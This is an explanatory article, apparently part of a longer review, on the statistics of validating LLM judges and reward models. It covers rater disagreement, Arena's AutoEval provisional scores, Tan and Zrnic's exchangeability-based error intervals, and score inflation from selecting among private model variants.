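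Raters may label the same item differently because they interpret it differently, make careless mistakes, or see several defensible answers and choose among them in different ways. Forced-choice labels don't show which of these reasons applies. If 30% of raters call a comment toxic, 30% may be convinced it is and the rest disagree. Or 60% may find both answers reasonable and choose at random, while the other 40% think it isn't toxic. Averaging labels from more raters doesn't distinguish these cases.

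This can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge. Imagine 100 comments, of which 40 are clearly fine, 20 are clearly toxic and 40 could reasonably be called either. Raters who must choose call all the borderline comments fine. Judge A does the same, while judge B calls them toxic but makes fewer mistakes on the clear cases:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear comments | 51 | 57 |
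| Agreement with the forced human labels | 91% | 57% |
| Correct decisions if a platform hides every comment that could reasonably be called toxic | 51% | 97% |

Standard validation would select judge A, which is much worse for this platform but would be better for one that hides only clearly toxic comments. Validating against forced labels in effect settles the choice between the two policies, although nobody asked the raters which one they preferred.

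Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial language models that rated text from Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Their method compares a judge's ratings with all the answers that raters find reasonable. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their method. An evaluator can collect these sets of reasonable answers by letting raters tick every defensible answer, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

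PPI cannot fix this problem, because it treats the human labels as correct. In the example, judge B would call 61% of the comments toxic. With enough data, PPI would correct this to 20%, the share of comments marked toxic in the forced labels, and put a narrow interval around it. The interval includes the uncertainty from which comments people happened to label, but not the uncertainty from the 40% of comments whose label depends on how raters settle a borderline case.

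Win rates have the same weakness. Suppose chatbot A's answer is clearly better on 25% of prompts, chatbot B's is clearly better on 30%, and either choice is defensible on the other 45%. A's win rate could then be anything from 25% to 70%, depending on how voters choose when either answer is defensible. Different voters, or a differently worded question, could change which chatbot is ahead even if the chatbots stayed the same.

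Choosing better-qualified raters helps only if raters disagree because they make mistakes. Dorner and colleagues note that crowdworkers can also be biased judges when measured against expert opinion. If the crowd's majority verdict is less accurate than the model being evaluated, even unlimited crowd labels can at most double the value of the expert labels. When qualified raters still disagree about what makes a good answer, Arawjo recommends having people label every item instead of using an LLM judge.

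## Arena's provisional scores for new models

Most of the corrections described so far need human labels on the model being evaluated, and a model has none on the day it is released. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, requires at least 1,000 human votes before it lists a public model, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced provisional scores, called AutoEval, for new models that lack these votes. The scores come from a reward model's votes and use no human votes on the new model, unlike Boyeau and colleagues' 2024 method of the same name.

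### From a new model's answers to a score

Arena's reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number. Arena trained it on millions of human votes, so that the answer people preferred tends to get the higher number. By Arena's account, the text version predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models prompted as judges. Scoring a new model takes four steps:

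1. Arena samples prompts from its live comparisons, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and splits a vote between them according to the difference. If the new model's answer scores 1 higher, it gets 73% of the vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with the human votes on the other models and computes scores by its usual method.

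The result is ready in under an hour. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive. Arena doesn't say how many votes are enough, or whether the human votes then replace the reward model's votes or are added to them.

The human votes in step 4 place the opponents on the scale, but they don't measure whether the reward model overrates the new model. Suppose the opponents all have a score of 1,400 and the reward model gives the new model 55% of the votes. On the usual chess-style scale, the new model will score about 1,435. If people would have given it only 53%, its score should be 1,421. Near an even win rate, each percentage point of error in the vote share changes the score by about 7 points, and sampling more prompts doesn't reduce that error.

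Arena's launch post describes no correction for this error. In late October 2026, Arena's evaluation policy did not mention AutoEval, and neither did its *Leaderboard Changelog*, where Arena says it records every change to its methodology. Arena's *Product Changelog* has one line about the launch and does not mention AutoEval again in later entries up to 27 October.

### Arena's test and close rivals

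To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released after that, so the reward model had seen no votes on them. Arena then compared the scores with the ones from live human votes. For this test of its own product, Arena reports a rank correlation above 0.98 and says that most AutoEval scores fell well within the live scores' confidence intervals.

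A rank correlation of 0.98 sounds nearly perfect, but it allows many mistakes between neighbours. Arena doesn't name the measure it used. The usual one, Spearman's, is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared errors in rank) / (k³ − k)

for k models. With 40 models, about the number in Arena's test, it gives:

| Mistake in the order of 40 models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Each odd-numbered model swapped with the next one down | 0.996 |
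| The best model placed tenth | 0.992 |
| The order reversed within every group of four | 0.981 |

The correlation stays high because most pairs of models are far apart in the ranking and therefore easy to order. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, listed agreement with human preference and the ability to separate models as distinct requirements for a benchmark.

Many models on a leaderboard have similar scores. On Arena's text-to-image leaderboard of 5 June 2026, the first model led the second by 112 points, but the fourth- to eighth-placed models scored 1,253, 1,245, 1,241, 1,234 and 1,232. Someone choosing among those five would learn little from a correlation that mostly reflects larger gaps.

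Arena also tested AutoEval on more than 40 models to see how often it picked the better of two. AutoEval was right over 90% of the time when the live scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. This is better evidence than the correlation, but its strength depends on which pairs Arena counted.

Taken literally, the 90% figure covers all pairs more than 10 points apart, including those hundreds of points apart. AutoEval made no mistakes on pairs more than 15 points apart, so every mistake would have to be on a pair 10 to 15 points apart. If the 40 models were evenly spread over 200 points, such pairs would make up only about 5% of the total, and AutoEval would be right about 95% of the time even if it got all of them wrong.

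If Arena instead meant pairs close to 10 points apart, the result is impressive, because a model with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of votes. Arena notes that even live human votes can't determine the order of models within 5 points of each other.

### Learning the error from earlier models

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) use human votes on earlier models to estimate how wrong a new model's AutoEval score might be. They measure the reward model's error on each earlier model and treat its error on the new model as one more draw from the same population. The method needs no human labels on the new model.

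The simpler of their two versions predicts the win rate that a set of human votes on the new model would show:

1. For each earlier model, subtract the reward model's win rate from the human one to get the gap.
2. Sort the gaps from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a low and a high gap from the list. With T earlier models and an allowed error of α, the low one is number (T + 1) × α/2, rounded down, and the high one is number (T + 1) × (1 − α/2), rounded up.
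4. Add each of the two gaps to the reward model's win rate for the new model. The results are the ends of the interval.

With 39 earlier models and a 90% target, the method uses the second-lowest and second-highest gaps. Suppose these are −4 and +1 percentage points, and the reward model gives the new model a win rate of 56%. The interval runs from 52% to 57%. More of it lies below 56% because the reward model's win rates for earlier models were mostly too high. Adding the average gap to 56% gives a single best estimate.

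The method requires at least 19 earlier models for a 90% interval. With fewer, it can't rule out even the most extreme errors, so the interval becomes infinitely wide. The reward model doesn't have to be good, since erratic errors just make the interval wide.

It does require task exchangeability, which means that shuffling the models, together with their human votes, would not change the probability of any outcome. The new model's gap is then equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the sorted list of gaps. It has a 2 in 40 chance of falling below the second-lowest earlier gap and a 2 in 40 chance of exceeding the second-highest, so it has a 90% chance of falling between them.

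The 90% coverage guarantee holds on average over new models. Coverage can be lower for models with features that make the reward model's error unusually large.

The other version estimates the win rate that an unlimited supply of human votes would give. It accounts for sampling error in the human votes on earlier models by putting a confidence interval around each gap, then choosing a low gap from the lower ends of those intervals and a high gap from the upper ends. It also accounts for sampling error in the reward model's votes on the new model. It divides the permitted 10% error between these two sources and assumes the worst case for how they combine, so its intervals tend to be too wide.

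### What the Arena data can show

Tan and Zrnic used 280,737 comparisons from Arena, each with a human vote and a vote from one of Arena's reward models. They covered 74 models, of which 73 served as test cases, with a median of 7,918 comparisons per model. Tan and Zrnic treated each model in turn as new and used the others to measure the reward model's error. For Bradley-Terry scores, they tested only the 30 newest models. The target was 90% coverage:

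| Quantity | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction | Median width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with unlimited human votes | 19% | 100% | 6.7 points |
| Win rate in the actual human votes | 19% | 91.8% | 3.2 points |
| Bradley-Terry score in the actual human votes | 73% | 93.3% | 0.15 |

The win rate with unlimited votes is unknown, so Tan and Zrnic checked the corrected and uncorrected win-rate intervals against the actual human votes. The uncorrected intervals have low coverage because they account only for sampling noise, which is small with thousands of comparisons per model.

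The figures of 91.8% and 93.3% look like evidence that the correction works, and Tan and Zrnic present them that way. But they would have been the same for any reward model, however erratic. With 73 models, each interval runs from the third-lowest to the third-highest gap among the other 72. The three models with the lowest gaps and the three with the highest therefore always fall outside their intervals, and the other 67 always fall inside. That makes 67 out of 73, or 91.8%. With 30 models, one at each end falls outside, leaving 28 out of 30, or 93.3%. (This assumes that no two models have exactly the same gap.)

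The wider intervals missed no models, though they could have missed some. In simulations where the assumption held and 100 earlier tasks were available, they contained the true value 98.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. They averaged 0.48 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, but the simulated bias varied so little that a width of about 0.33 would have been enough. The intervals may therefore have covered every model in the Arena data because they were wider than necessary.

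The Arena experiment did not split models by release date, so it could use errors measured on later models to predict an earlier model's score. A real test would measure the errors on older models and predict the results of newer ones. Tan and Zrnic did this for opinion surveys, using language models to imitate the respondents. They used errors from a 2016 survey to predict 33 averages in the 2020 survey. Their intervals were meant to contain 85% of the true values and contained 97%, with a median width of 30 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar test on presidential approval, the intervals contained all eight pairs of later results.

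Tan and Zrnic also don't say whether Arena had trained the reward model on votes for the same 73 models. If it had, the reward model's errors on them were probably smaller than on a new model, which would make the intervals too narrow.

### How useful such intervals would be

Unlike the coverage figures, the interval widths are informative. An interval 6.7 points wide is about as precise as one from 600 human votes. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, enough for an interval about 5.2 points wide. The reward model's advantage is that its interval is available on the first day.

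The Bradley-Terry interval is 0.15 wide on the model's logarithmic scale. If Arena uses the usual 400-point conversion, this is about 26 points, or a margin of roughly 13 on each side. The live scores near the top of the text-to-image leaderboard had margins of 4 to 9 points.

If the same width applied to image models, a new model scoring 1,241 on that leaderboard could have a live score from 1,228 to 1,254. This would put it between fourth and ninth place, even if all the other scores were exact. Arena already reports a range of possible ranks for each model, which it calls a "rank spread". A rank spread for an AutoEval score would need to account for the reward model's error as well as the noise in its votes.

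These results are compatible with Arena's own test. If the errors follow a bell curve and 90% are within 13 points, slightly more than half are within 6 points. Arena's statement that "most" AutoEval scores matched the live ones could therefore be true even though many missed by enough to change a model's rank.

### New models that differ from earlier ones

Tan and Zrnic acknowledge that exchangeability may fail, and they prove a limit on how much coverage can drop as a result. The limit depends on how much the probability of any event can change when the new model and an earlier model swap places in the list of gaps, averaged over the earlier models. It is calculated once for the lower end of the interval and once for the upper.

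An evaluator can reduce the penalty by giving more weight to earlier models that resemble the new one, but nobody can calculate the penalty because it depends on the new model's unknown gap. The evaluator also can't rely on only a few similar models. Each weight is at most 1, and the weights must add up to at least 19 for a 90% interval, so five earlier models from the same company wouldn't be enough.

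The assumption would most commonly fail when a model comes from a new family. A company's models tend to share a style, so the reward model may make similar errors on all of them. When Tan and Zrnic treated one model as new, other models from the same company could remain among the earlier models, which makes the test easier than predicting the first model from a new company. Holding out all of a company's models together would be a better test.

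A reward model usually starts out as a language model and may keep that model's preference for its own responses. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. It is unknown whether Arena's reward model similarly favours one model family, but if it does, errors measured on other families would not reveal this bias.

A model that is stronger than all its predecessors can also fall outside the range, and people most want early scores for such models. Suppose the reward model reports only 80% of each model's distance from an even win rate. If earlier models had true win rates between 40% and 60%, their gaps (true minus reported win rate) would range from −2 to +2 points. A new model with a true win rate of 70% would get 66% from the reward model, a gap of +4. The interval would extend only to 68% and miss the true value.

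### Models trained against the reward model

Developers also use reward models for training. A model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the reward model overrates some feature, such as confident phrasing, training will tend to make that feature more common in the model's answers. Arena's reward model may overrate the same feature even if the developer used a different one, since two reward models trained on similar votes are likely to share some errors.

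If training raises a model's win rate by 6 points according to the reward model but by only 2 points according to people, its gap falls by 4 points. A model whose gap was −1 before training would then have a gap of −5, which is outside the earlier example's range of −4 to +1, so the interval would miss its true win rate.

Training on Arena votes can produce real improvements. In October 2026, Arena described a method that trained image models on 5 million of its votes, combined with written criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. An automatic score alone couldn't have shown how much of the improvement people would notice.

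An earlier dispute was also about whether a gain under an LLM judge is evidence of a gain with human voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that raising Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's fine-tuning data increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge and no human labels, so the result was not evidence of a similar gain on Arena itself. AutoEval's judge is closer to Arena's voters because Arena trained it on their votes, but it also scores a new model without human labels. Arena's objection therefore applies to AutoEval's score for a model that was trained to score well with a similar judge.

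### Choosing the best of many private variants

Before a release, a developer can test several versions of a model on Arena under code names and publish only the one it chooses. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025. They argue that picking the version with the highest score inflates the result, because that score is likely to reflect luck as well as quality.

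"The Leaderboard Illusion" shows the role of luck with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and that such differences are expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the concern that a developer can benefit from the noise by publishing the higher score.

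The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but describe its result inconsistently, once as about 100 points from 10 variants and once as about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and this spread determined the result. In Arena's own simulation with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. That is plausible, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such scores is typically 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Ties between answers would reduce the noise somewhat.

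Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds two arguments. The first is that variants can differ in real quality, and helping developers find the best one is part of a benchmark's job. The second is that the effect of luck shrinks toward zero because Arena keeps collecting votes after the release.

That last argument fails for AutoEval because fresh votes from the same reward model repeat its mistakes. If the reward model overrates a variant's style on one set of prompts, it will probably do so on the next set too. Fresh human votes have independent noise, so they show when a variant won by luck.

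Suppose a developer ranks 27 variants by their AutoEval scores. The variants' true quality and the reward model's error each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's score will be about 14 points above the average variant's. About 7 of those points will be error, and collecting more reward-model votes won't reduce that error.

This kind of selection also breaks task exchangeability. If the errors on earlier models had the same 5-point spread but nobody had selected those models by AutoEval score, a 90% interval would allow for errors of about 8 points in either direction. Under a normal approximation, it would contain the selected variant's true score only about 60% of the time. Coverage would be closer to 90% if developers had chosen the earlier models in the same way from similar numbers of variants, because the errors on those models would then include the effect of selection.

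Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models from a large pool before a full live evaluation. This is a reasonable way to save votes if new human votes then decide among the finalists. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*, but doesn't say in its launch post whether developers can get AutoEval scores for unreleased variants.

### When the first human votes arrive

In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the policy in force in October 2026, Arena calls such scores "preliminary" and requires only "enough" fresh votes. A published threshold would also help readers of AutoEval scores, who can't tell how long a score will depend on the reward model.

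An evaluator can improve the estimate before thousands of votes come in. Tan and Zrnic suggest building one 95% interval from the new human votes and another from the reward model's errors on earlier models, then keeping only the values in both. The combined interval has at least 90% coverage if both methods' assumptions hold. For example, if the reward model's interval is 51–58% and 400 human votes give 44–54%, the combined interval is 51–54%.

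The two intervals may also fail to overlap, as they would if the human votes gave 39–49% instead. This should happen for at most 10% of new models, so it is a warning that the new model differs from the earlier ones. The evaluator can then discard the earlier errors and apply PPI++ to the new human votes to measure the reward model's bias on the new model directly.
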